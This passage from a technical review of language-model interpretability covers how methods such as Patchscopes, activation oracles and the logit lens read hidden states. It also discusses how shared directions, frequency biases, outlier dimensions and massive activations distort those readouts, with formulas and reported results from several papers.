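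Patchscopes also avoids some of the geometric problems. In the Diana example, the saved state goes back into the layer it came from, so the layers above receive it in roughly the coordinates and scale they normally work with. Methods that train a model to read states can still have trouble with scale. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about another model's states. It adds each state to the placeholder's state instead of replacing it, because replacement made the norms grow too much during training.

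### When the description adds something

The description of Diana at layer 6 also mentions Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. The state might contain these facts, or it might contain only enough to identify Diana, with the model supplying the rest from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers above can add information, though those layers can't take anything more from the original prompt, because it isn't part of the second run. The placeholder can also interfere, because later positions still have access to its original states in the layers below the replacement. The researchers suggest this as one reason descriptions became less accurate after about layer 5.

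Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such descriptions depend on the states. On questions such as which currency a country uses, they compared Patchscopes and a trained describer with the same model answering from the original text alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the trained describer both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, the trained describer 61%, and Patchscopes 27%.

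They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy did about as well as the trained describer on most tasks, so a describer could score well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues used a describer that knew facts the model under study didn't, it drew its answers from its own knowledge. A correct answer on tasks like these therefore isn't evidence that a description reflects the hidden state, though the results don't rule out that some descriptions do.

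A better test is whether a describer can report something that isn't in the prompt. *Activation Oracles* evaluates its describers this way, and Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, use models fine-tuned to encode a secret word that never appears in their output. Free descriptions come with no measure of confidence, so the 2026 paper compares five ways of estimating it. Having the describer score each answer on a list was more accurate on all four describers tested and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but the investigator has to be able to list the possible answers in advance. Like the vocabulary, this is a fixed list of candidates, but the investigator chooses it, so the candidates needn't be single tokens.

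Another approach is to check whether a description contains enough to rebuild the state. Natural language autoencoders, which *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) discusses, train one model to describe a state and another to reconstruct it from the description. This training discourages descriptions that omit what the reconstruction needs. It is less clear that it discourages invention, because it hardly penalizes a false detail that barely changes the reconstructed vector. If the training measures squared distance, large coordinates will also count for more than small ones, whatever they mean.

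LatentLens only returns existing captions, so it can't invent text, but the words around a match can still mislead. In a sample of 50 matches that the judge had accepted, Krojer and colleagues found that the preceding words improved the interpretation in 64% of cases and were misleading or irrelevant in 8%. Descriptions can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned describers that may fail to mention particular concepts even when the state contains them.

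## Does a direction shared by all states change which word comes first?

In the earlier worked example, every state contained the offset (3, 0, 0, 0), and the logit lens returned "the" whatever the text was about. Real hidden states also share a direction, often a strong one. Whether this direction changes the top word depends on how it aligns with the token vectors and on whether the states are read with the logit lens or by nearest token.

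### What cancels and what doesn't

Let $m$ be the average hidden state at a layer over many texts, and write a particular state as $h = m + d$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its logits are

$$W_U h = W_U m + W_U d$$

The first term is the same for every text, so it acts as a fixed preference for some tokens over others. Only the second term depends on the text. The final normalisation divides both terms by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative weight. If $w_i$ is token $i$'s row of $W_U$, token $i$ ranks above token $j$ only when

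$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot d > (w_j - w_i)\cdot m$$

Token $i$ ranks above token $j$ only if its lead from the text is larger than token $j$'s lead from the shared direction. In the worked example, $m$ = (3, 0, 0, 0) puts "the" 6 ahead of "Paris", and $d$ = (1, 3, 0, 0) puts "Paris" 1 ahead of "the", so "the" scores 5 higher overall.

A long shared vector doesn't have to give any token a head start. If the offset were (0, 0, 0, 100), all the states would point in nearly the same direction, but every row of $W_U$ in the example has a zero in the fourth coordinate, so the order of the words would stay the same. (The probabilities would still flatten, as they did with the earlier outlier.)

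Token vectors can share a direction too. Let $c$ be the average row of $W_U$, and write each row as $w_i = c + e_i$. Then

$$h\cdot w_i = h\cdot c + h\cdot e_i$$

and $h\cdot c$ is the same for every token. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so $c$ has no effect on the ranking or the probabilities. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, prove this and use it to stop logits from growing out of control in training, by subtracting the average row after every step. At five model sizes from 16 to 221 million parameters, the best test loss stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training.

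They also show that $h\cdot c$ is the average logit. The raw logit of "Paris" can therefore rise from one layer to the next just because all the logits rise, which is a reason to plot the gap between two logits instead.

Adding $c$ can change which word comes first under cosine similarity, because cosine similarity divides each dot product by the length of the token's vector, which depends on $c$. As an example, we can take the state (1, 3, 0, 0) and add (0, −4, 0, 0) to every row of $W_U$ in the worked example.

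| Token | New row | Logit before → after | Probability before and after | Cosine before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (2, −4, 0, 0) | 2 → −10 | 0.316 | 0.32 → −0.71 |
| "Paris" | (0, −3, 0, 0) | 3 → −9 | 0.595 | 0.95 → −0.95 |
| "Rome" | (0, −4, 1, 0) | 0 → −12 | 0.089 | 0.00 → −0.92 |

Normalising the logits gives the probabilities. The logit lens still ranks "Paris" first, with the same probability, but nearest-token reading now ranks it last.

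The cancellation applies only to a vector that is added to every row. Adding $c$ to a hidden state can still change which word comes first. In one model that Stollenwerk and colleagues trained, the dot product of a token's row with $c$ averages 4.9 but ranges from about −2.9 to 9.6, so adding $c$ to a state would raise some logits by about 12.5 more than others, before normalisation.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) computes the singular value decomposition of $W_U$, which finds the directions in a state that move the logits most. Miyashita treats these directions as the basic axes along which a model selects words. The first direction is 3.8 times as strong as the second in Gemma-2-2B, 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. But the decomposition doesn't subtract $c$ first, so part of the first direction's strength may come from moving all the logits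 together, which doesn't change which word comes first.

The tokens at the end of each direction are more informative. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction's top tokens are punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". In Gemma-2-2B they are fragments of English spelled with the long s, which printers stopped using around 1800. If Gemma's states at some layer shared an offset along that direction, the logit lens could return archaic spellings for texts that have nothing to do with them. (The offset might also point the other way and suppress them, since the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary.)

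### How strong the shared directions are

For states of equal length, the average cosine similarity between random pairs is the share of the squared length that belongs to $m$:

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reports that the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2, and rises steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. If the vectors all had the same length, the part they share would account for about 60% of the squared length in the middle layers and nearly all of it in the last layer.

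GPT-2 still predicts different words from these nearly parallel last-layer states, so the small part that differs between texts must be enough to outweigh any advantage the shared part gives to particular words. A high average cosine makes it harder to compare two states by angle, but it is weak evidence that the top word is wrong.

*IsoScore* criticizes the measure because it mostly reflects the mean, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) also criticizes how many claims about isotropy rest on it. One or two very large coordinates can also raise the measure's value.

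*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) found that the token vectors of an English–German translation model lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost all pairs. *Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) disputed the cone shape, finding that the vectors had drifted together in common directions and that a simple transformation made them isotropic again. If the problem is mostly drift, it is close to adding a single vector $c$ to every token vector, and $c$ cancels in the logit lens.

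### Where the shared directions come from

Gao and colleagues attribute the cone to how training treats rare words. At each step, training moves the correct next token's vector towards the current hidden state and every other token's vector away from it. Rare words are almost never the correct token, so their vectors all move away from nearly every state the model produces.

They prove a version of this for a token that never appears in the training data. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the token's vector along that direction keeps lowering the loss, without limit on the distance. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the states, the region they enclose, doesn't contain the origin. A strong shared direction in the states makes this likely, so anisotropic states can produce anisotropic token vectors. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate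 All Tokens* (2021), freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training reduced the problem for all tokens, which fits this account.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that the explanation is incomplete because the pushes balance. Suppose the correct word is "Paris" and the model gives "the", "Paris" and "Rome" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the three words' vectors by amounts proportional to −0.3$h$, +0.4$h$ and −0.1$h$. These sum to zero, so the average vector does not move.

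Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, breaks this balance. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk find that for a token's vector this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If "Rome" is 100 times rarer than the other two words, its update becomes ten times larger relative to theirs. The updates are then −0.3$h$, +0.4$h$ and −1.0$h$, which sum to −0.9$h$, so the average vector drifts.

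Their modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, uses the same running average for every token. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, it reduced the length of the average token vector from 63–82% of a typical token vector's length to 1–3%. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the figure fell from 40–45% to 3–14%.

These larger models also come close to testing the cancellation argument. With Coupled Adam, the correlation between the cosine similarity of two words' vectors and human ratings of their similarity rose from about 0.53 to 0.67, while the test loss changed by at most 0.016. Most of the shift therefore seems to have affected comparisons of vectors by angle but hardly affected prediction. The test is imperfect because the new optimiser also changed other properties of the vectors. For example, frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones under the old optimiser but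 longer ones under the new one.

None of this explains why hidden states share a direction, and researchers disagree about whether transformers inevitably produce one. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, studied models in which rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. Models that read and predict characters or bytes had high average cosines in at least one layer, and so did most transformers for images. The average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were isotropic.

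Godey and colleagues also passed random inputs through an untrained transformer layer, and the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. When they added a common vector to the inputs, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer positions. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that a shared direction is one way to get it. For GPT-2 and some speech models, they found no significant correlation across layers between the average cosine and the length of $m$, which they take as a sign that a common drift may not fully explain why hidden states are alike. But the average cosine depends on the length of $m$ relative to the length of the states. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so $m$ could grow while its relative length shrank.

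Machina and Mercer (2024) reply with a counterexample in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. The final LayerNorm of the large Pythia models develops during training in a way that makes them isotropic. Machina and Mercer attribute this to Pythia's separate input and output tables, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk note that this agrees with their own analysis of Adam. A model whose final normalisation makes the last layer's states isotropic could still have a strong shared direction in earlier layers, so the two findings are less opposed than the titles suggest. This would also explain why isotropic outputs don't guarantee a good early readout, since the final normalisation learns to handle the last layer's offset, but the logit lens applies it to earlier states, which have a different offset. Early logit-lens readouts are badly biased in Pythia 6.9B, the second-largest model in the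 family.

More recent work emphasizes training more than architecture. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that batch size and weight decay strongly affect effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. Larger batches raised effective rank without reliably improving the model. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed token vectors across training checkpoints in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families and found that frequent tokens moved less than rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). The pattern was weak or absent on average in EuroBERT, whose developers balanced the training data across languages. The strength of a shared direction should therefore be measured in each model and layer.

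### Frequent words

The theorem about rare tokens suggests that the shared direction should favour frequent words. If the vectors of rare tokens have negative dot products with nearly all states, they also have a negative dot product with the average state, so $W_U m$ should lower the scores of rare words relative to those of frequent ones.

GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds the same learned bias $b$ to every normalised state, which adds $W_U b$ to the logits of every text. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 Small the dot product of $b$ with a word's vector correlates with the word's frequency in the training corpus (a rank correlation of 0.78). The paper also gives the model's perplexity on real text, and the KL divergence between its average prediction and the corpus frequencies, after $b$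 is removed.

| GPT-2 size | KL divergence with $b$ | KL divergence without $b$ | Perplexity with $b$ | Perplexity without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

This is direct evidence that a vector shared by all states can have a large and useful effect on the output. Without $b$, the small model gives rare words too much probability, and its generated text contains more proper nouns, repetition and broken grammar. In the two largest models, removing $b$ has little effect, so they must represent most of the frequency information elsewhere.

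The logit lens applies the final normalisation in full, so it includes $b$ at every layer. On GPT-2 Small, part of an early readout's preference for "the" therefore comes from the output step and would appear whatever the layer contained. Models with RMSNorm usually have no such bias. Their average logit for a token depends entirely on the average normalised state, so any fixed preference for frequent words must be in the states.

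A preference for frequent words isn't necessarily an error. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. They listed each model's ten most probable next tokens for each passage and called a token a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists. For every model and collection, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000 lists. The most common hubs included the comma, the line break, "the" and "and".

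In all five models and on every collection, top predictions were right more often when they were hubs. On one collection, Pythia's top predictions were right 39% of the time when they were hubs, compared with 28% for other tokens. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. The number of times a token appeared in Pythia's lists for that collection had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the token's frequency there, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. A single fixed vector would favour the same tokens everywhere, so some of the preference for frequent words must be in $d$, the part of the state that changes with the text.

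Comparing vectors by distance produced a different kind of hub. When Nielsen and colleagues looked for each token's nearest neighbours among the other rows of $W_U$, the hubs were mostly junk tokens. In Pythia they were long runs of spaces, and in OPT they included a padding marker and the token "madeupword0000". The hubs were unrelated to token frequency. Many of them probably arise because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal, so a vector slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. Using cosine similarity, or equivalently the distance between vectors scaled to the same length, removed the high hubness only for OLMo.

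These experiments compared tokens with tokens and final states with final states. Nearest-token reading compares states with tokens, so it may not have the same hubs, but nothing in the method prevents them. If it returns the same strange token for many unrelated texts, that token is more likely to be a hub than a prediction. If the logit lens keeps returning "the", though, the model may actually be giving it a high probability.

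### Removing the shared direction

The table lists several standard formulas for removing shared structure from vectors. In these formulas, $m_\ell$ is the average state at layer $\ell$, $m_L$ is the average at the last layer, $u_k$ are the directions along which states vary most (the top principal components), $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W_U$.

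| Remedy | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average state | $h - m_\ell$ | the fixed preference, including any part the model keeps |
| Replace it with the last layer's average | $h - m_\ell + m_L$ | only the early layer's own offset |
| Remove top components | $d - \sum_k (u_k\cdot d)\,u_k$ | all content along the removed directions |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2} d$ | how strongly the states use each direction |
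| Causal inner product | $x^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} y$ | differences in length between token vectors, if used for cosine |

Subtracting the average state is the right correction only if later layers remove the offset. If the offset is part of how the model encodes word frequency and remains after the last layer, subtracting it ranks rare words too high, much as removing $b$ did in GPT-2 Small.

Removing the shared component also makes the readout more confident, because the final normalisation rescales the remainder to a standard size. If the states have equal length and an average cosine of 0.6, the remainder has 40% of the squared length on average, and normalising it multiplies the logit gaps it produces by about 1.6. With an average cosine of 0.99, the factor is 10. Dividing by the root mean square of the original state instead avoids this.

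Replacing the average is safer. The difference $m_L - m_\ell$ is exactly the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out, and computing it requires only the average states from a sample of text, with no training. Belrose and colleagues include a learned constant in the tuned lens for the same purpose, but they choose it to match the final probabilities. Both constants depend on the sample of text used. Even the model's own frequency offset, $b$, changes with its training text. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation of $b$ with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

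Removing top components is riskier because the directions of greatest variation may contain something of interest. Suppose the texts are all about European capitals, and the states differ mostly in whether "Paris" or "Rome" scores higher. The top component is then proportional to (0, 1, −1, 0). Removing it from (1, 3, 0, 0) leaves (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0), which ties the two cities and puts "the" first. A targeted version removes a direction with a known meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the direction of $b$ from BERT's token vectors, which lowered their average cosine from 0.15 to 0.09, so word frequency accounted for some but not most of the anisotropy.

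Whitening rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. It can help when comparing two states by angle, but it doesn't suit the logit lens. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second has one of 3, whitening turns (1, 3, 0, 0) into (2, 1, 0, 0), and "the" beats "Paris" by 4 to 1 only because the units changed. One could adjust $W_U$ to compensate, but then

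$$\big(W_U\Sigma^{1/2}\big)\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}d\big) = W_U d$$

and the result is the same as subtracting the average. Whitening therefore either distorts the logits or adds nothing to them.

The causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed, addresses a problem with angles between token vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_U$ with $W_U A^{-1}$ and the normalised state $h$ with $Ah$ leaves every logit unchanged but alters the angles between rows. The model's predictions therefore can't tell us which angles are the right ones. Weighting by $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ gives the same answer for every choice of $A$, and because a covariance matrix ignores the mean, it isn't affected by $c$. To compare a state with a token, one can use the matching cosine:

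$$\frac{h\cdot e_i}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_W h}\,\sqrt{e_i^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}e_i}}$$

The numerator is the token's logit minus the average logit, so this is the logit-lens ranking with each token's score divided by a measure of its vector's length. Unlike cosine similarity in the earlier table, it gives the same nearest token when one vector is added to every row. But $h$ still includes the average state $m$, so an offset that favours "the" still favours it. Dividing by length can also remove an advantage that the model uses.

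Few studies test these formulas directly on the logit lens, and most of the evidence about intermediate layers is indirect. A wrong fixed preference could explain the bias of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B, but so could representational drift. The tuned lens uses both a matrix and a constant, so its gains don't show how much the constant contributes.

Nadaf's diagonal correction gives a rough upper limit on how much of the squared distance between an intermediate state and the last hidden state comes from a shared offset. The correction includes a free offset, and the offset that most reduces this distance is $m_L - m_\ell$, the difference between the two layers' averages. If the fitting found the best solution, this difference can account for no more of the distance than the whole correction removed, which averaged less than 25% in each of the three model families. By this measure, most of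 the distance isn't a shared offset. But even a small share could decide the top word if it lies along a direction that separates frequent tokens from rare ones.

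## Are outlier dimensions noise or part of the prediction?

Much of the direction that hidden states share can lie along only one to three coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* averages each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. The models have 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would contribute about 0.13% of the total if all contributed equally. The table shows each model at its most anisotropic layer.

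| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variance in cosine explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

The last column matters most for comparing states. A coordinate with the same large value in every state would raise all the cosines but barely change which pairs are closest. But the outlier coordinates also vary from token to token, so removing three of them from BERT almost completely changes which pairs count as similar.

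### Two ways to distort a readout

Suppose that coordinate $k$ of a hidden state has a very large value $x$, and the other coordinates together have length $s$. With RMSNorm, the gap between the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$z_i - z_j = \frac{g_k\,(w_{ik} - w_{jk})\,x + r}{\sqrt{(x^2 + s^2)/d}}$$

where $g_k$ is the gain, $w_{ik}$ is token $i$'s entry in $W_U$ at coordinate $k$, and $r$ is the lead that the other coordinates give token $i$. As $x$ grows, the first term levels off at $\pm\sqrt{d}\,g_k(w_{ik} - w_{jk})$, while the contribution of $r$ shrinks towards zero. If $W_U$ reads the coordinate, the readout moves towards one fixed list of tokens, whatever the text. If $W_U$ ignores it, the probabilities flatten.

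In the toy state (1, 3, 0, 100) that showed the flattening, an entry of 0.1 in the row for "Rome" was enough to put "Rome" first. Nearest-token reading also wrongly ranks "Rome" first, with a cosine of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for "Paris".

A small RMSNorm gain can stop an outlier coordinate from changing which word ranks first, but not from shrinking the contribution of the other coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) finds that models often learn very small gains for outlier coordinates, such as 0.006 where the average is 1. With that gain, the logit of "Rome" falls from 0.20 to 0.001 and "Paris" is first again, but the three words still have nearly equal probabilities. A coordinate with such a small gain mostly controls the scale of the others. However, the logit lens uses only the final normalisation, whose gains may differ from those inside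 the layers.

### The case for noise

*All Bark and No Bite* tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also matter for prediction by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring the KL divergence from the original output. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing a dominant coordinate hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its influence on prediction was smaller in BERT. The test removed each coordinate after the normalisation had divided by the size of the whole vector, so it doesn't measure flattening. It also doesn't show the effect of removing several coordinates at once.

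The outlier dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of first-position tokens have an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

The proposed remedy is to standardise each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

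$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After the vectors were standardised, cosine similarity agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT, and the final layers no longer looked worse than the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest. The effect of standardising also depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports that for Llama 2, similarities before and after standardising had a rank correlation of 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another.

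This is good evidence that outliers can spoil comparisons of the angles between hidden states. It doesn't justify standardising before the logit lens, because standardising is whitening applied to one coordinate at a time and has the same drawbacks when used with the lens.

### Removing outliers from every layer

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva et al. (2021) removed outlier coordinates from every layer's output in BERT and related models by setting their gain and bias to zero in the LayerNorm that ends each layer. Removing two outlier coordinates raised BERT-base's loss from 2.30 to 4.53 and RoBERTa's from 1.99 to 7.85, while removing two random coordinates raised each loss by about 0.01. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti et al. (2022) repeated the experiment on BERT-base and found that accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows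 from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%.

This result is compatible with the noise view because the two experiments differ in where the damage can occur. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the coordinates only from BERT's last layer, the model worked almost as well, and the loss rose as they included more of the earlier layers. So the later layers depend on these coordinates, even if the output step hardly does. The logit lens skips the later layers, so a coordinate can be vital to the model and still interfere with the readout.

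The model can also learn to do without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two coordinates from BERT before fine-tuning, scores on the downstream tasks fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 8.6 to 44.1 points when they removed them after fine-tuning. This suggests that the other weights had come to depend on these coordinates, not that the coordinates held information about the text that nothing else could supply.

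Puccetti and colleagues investigated how later layers use the outlier dimensions. In BERT, the size of these dimensions correlates with how often the input token appeared in the training data, and without them the model no longer attends heavily to punctuation and special tokens. The effect of removing a dimension varies with depth, even within one model. Removing dimension 381 does the most damage in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with frequency is highest. Dimension 308 correlates with frequency in the early layers, but removing it does more damage to word prediction in layers near the end.

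### A default of predicting frequent words

The best evidence that outliers can be part of the prediction comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), who studied the last layer of eight models in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They gave each model 50,000 100-word Wikipedia passages and called a coordinate an outlier if its median absolute value was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. They then set either the outliers or all the other coordinates to zero.

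| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Different tokens predicted, full → without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
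| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia 12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. These two words make up 7.5% of the correct answers, which explains how the model can still get some predictions right with so few coordinates.

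Macocco and colleagues then asked how a model with such a default ever predicts a rare word. In passages where Pythia 12B predicts the token "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States", but the other 5,084 coordinates add enough to "States" to put it first. They found the same pattern for other tokens. The outliers behave like a constant added to the logits, much like the fixed boost to frequent words that a shared direction can produce. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 150, so a readout that dropped these coordinates would greatly underestimate the odds of "the".

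The rule doesn't hold for every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the tokens they seem to favour nearly cancel out, and removing the outliers has little effect. These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same table for input and output, though two cases are too few to show that this is the reason. Stable LM depends on its outliers, but removing them makes its predictions less varied, so they must do something else there.

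The results also seem to conflict with those of Puccetti and colleagues, who found that removing BERT's outliers shifted its predictions toward frequent words. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. It may also matter where the outliers are removed. Damaging every layer of BERT could leave it unable to use the context, so that it falls back on common words. Removing outliers at Pythia's last layer leaves the context intact but takes away the tendency to default to common words.

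In Pythia 12B, most of the last-layer outliers aren't outliers in earlier layers, so the logit lens could underrate frequent words in those layers, as Gupta and colleagues found in the smaller Pythia 6.9B. Part of the difference between layers may, though, come from how the values were measured. Macocco and colleagues multiply the last-layer values directly by $W_U$ and list the final normalisation's weights and biases among the causes of the outliers, so they appear to measure these values after that normalisation. The logit lens applies the same normalisation at every layer. But it leaves out the last feed-forward part's contribution at every earlier layer, and that part writes strongly to the outlier coordinates. In the second-strongest direction of its output matrix, 25 of the 43 unusually large entries fall on outliers.

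Pythia 12B's training history suggests that it defaulted to common words before it developed most of its outliers. After 500 training steps, it has one outlier and already predicts words such as "the" and "and" too often. At step 3,000 it has 22 outliers, but removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. By step 64,000, removing its 21 outliers lowers accuracy by 5.4 points.

### Massive activations

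Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, although they can occur in the same coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. LLaMA2-7B has at most four in a typical text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Their averages are about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

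Setting these four values to zero at the layer where they first appear ruins the model's predictions, but setting them to their averages leaves its perplexity at 5.47. Their exact values therefore hold no information about the text. Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that have these values, and those tokens contribute almost the same update everywhere. An attention head that has nothing to retrieve can therefore attend to them harmlessly, an effect known as an attention sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the values' sudden appearance to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block, which triggers them when it is large enough (or small enough, in some models).

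These outliers severely distort a readout, but only at a few positions. In LLaMA2-7B, two values of 2,557 and −1,507 among 4,096 coordinates give a root mean square of about 46, so the final normalisation reduces an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.004. The logit lens at that position mostly shows which tokens have large entries in two columns of $W_U$, whatever the text. The normalising factor at other positions is unaffected.

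Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, massive activations don't occur in the coordinates that are large for many tokens. But Qiu and colleagues report that in Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others, so skipping the first token would remove only part of the problem.

### Directions that the output step barely reads

An outlier coordinate is a special case of a strong direction, which may or may not affect the logits through $W_U$. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) ranks all directions in Llama 2's hidden states by how much they move the logits and calls the 5% that move them least "dark". In the 13B model, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, the dark directions span 256.

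Cancedda's experiments suggest that the model uses the dark directions for attention sinks. Cancedda had started from the idea that they hold long-range information without affecting the next prediction. The feed-forward part of layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the first token's state, and the last few layers erase it. Removing the dark part of the first token's state alone made the loss jump, but replacing the dark part of every other token's state with one from a different text did not. When the dark directions were kept, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

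The dark part of a state still contributes to the normalising factor. For ordinary tokens, the dark part is on average less than 0.75 times as long as the rest of the state. At 0.75, it makes the whole state $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long, so normalising shrinks the gaps between logits by 20%. This modestly reduces confidence without changing the order of the words.

This flattening may be part of the model's prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, and similar ones in GPT-2 Small, that write mainly to directions $W_U$ barely reads. They change the model's confidence through the normalisation without changing the predicted token. Deleting those directions before normalising would make a readout at the last layer more confident than the model's own output. At earlier layers, it is harder to tell whether the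 flattening is part of the prediction, because later layers may still remove its cause.

### Why outliers sit on single coordinates

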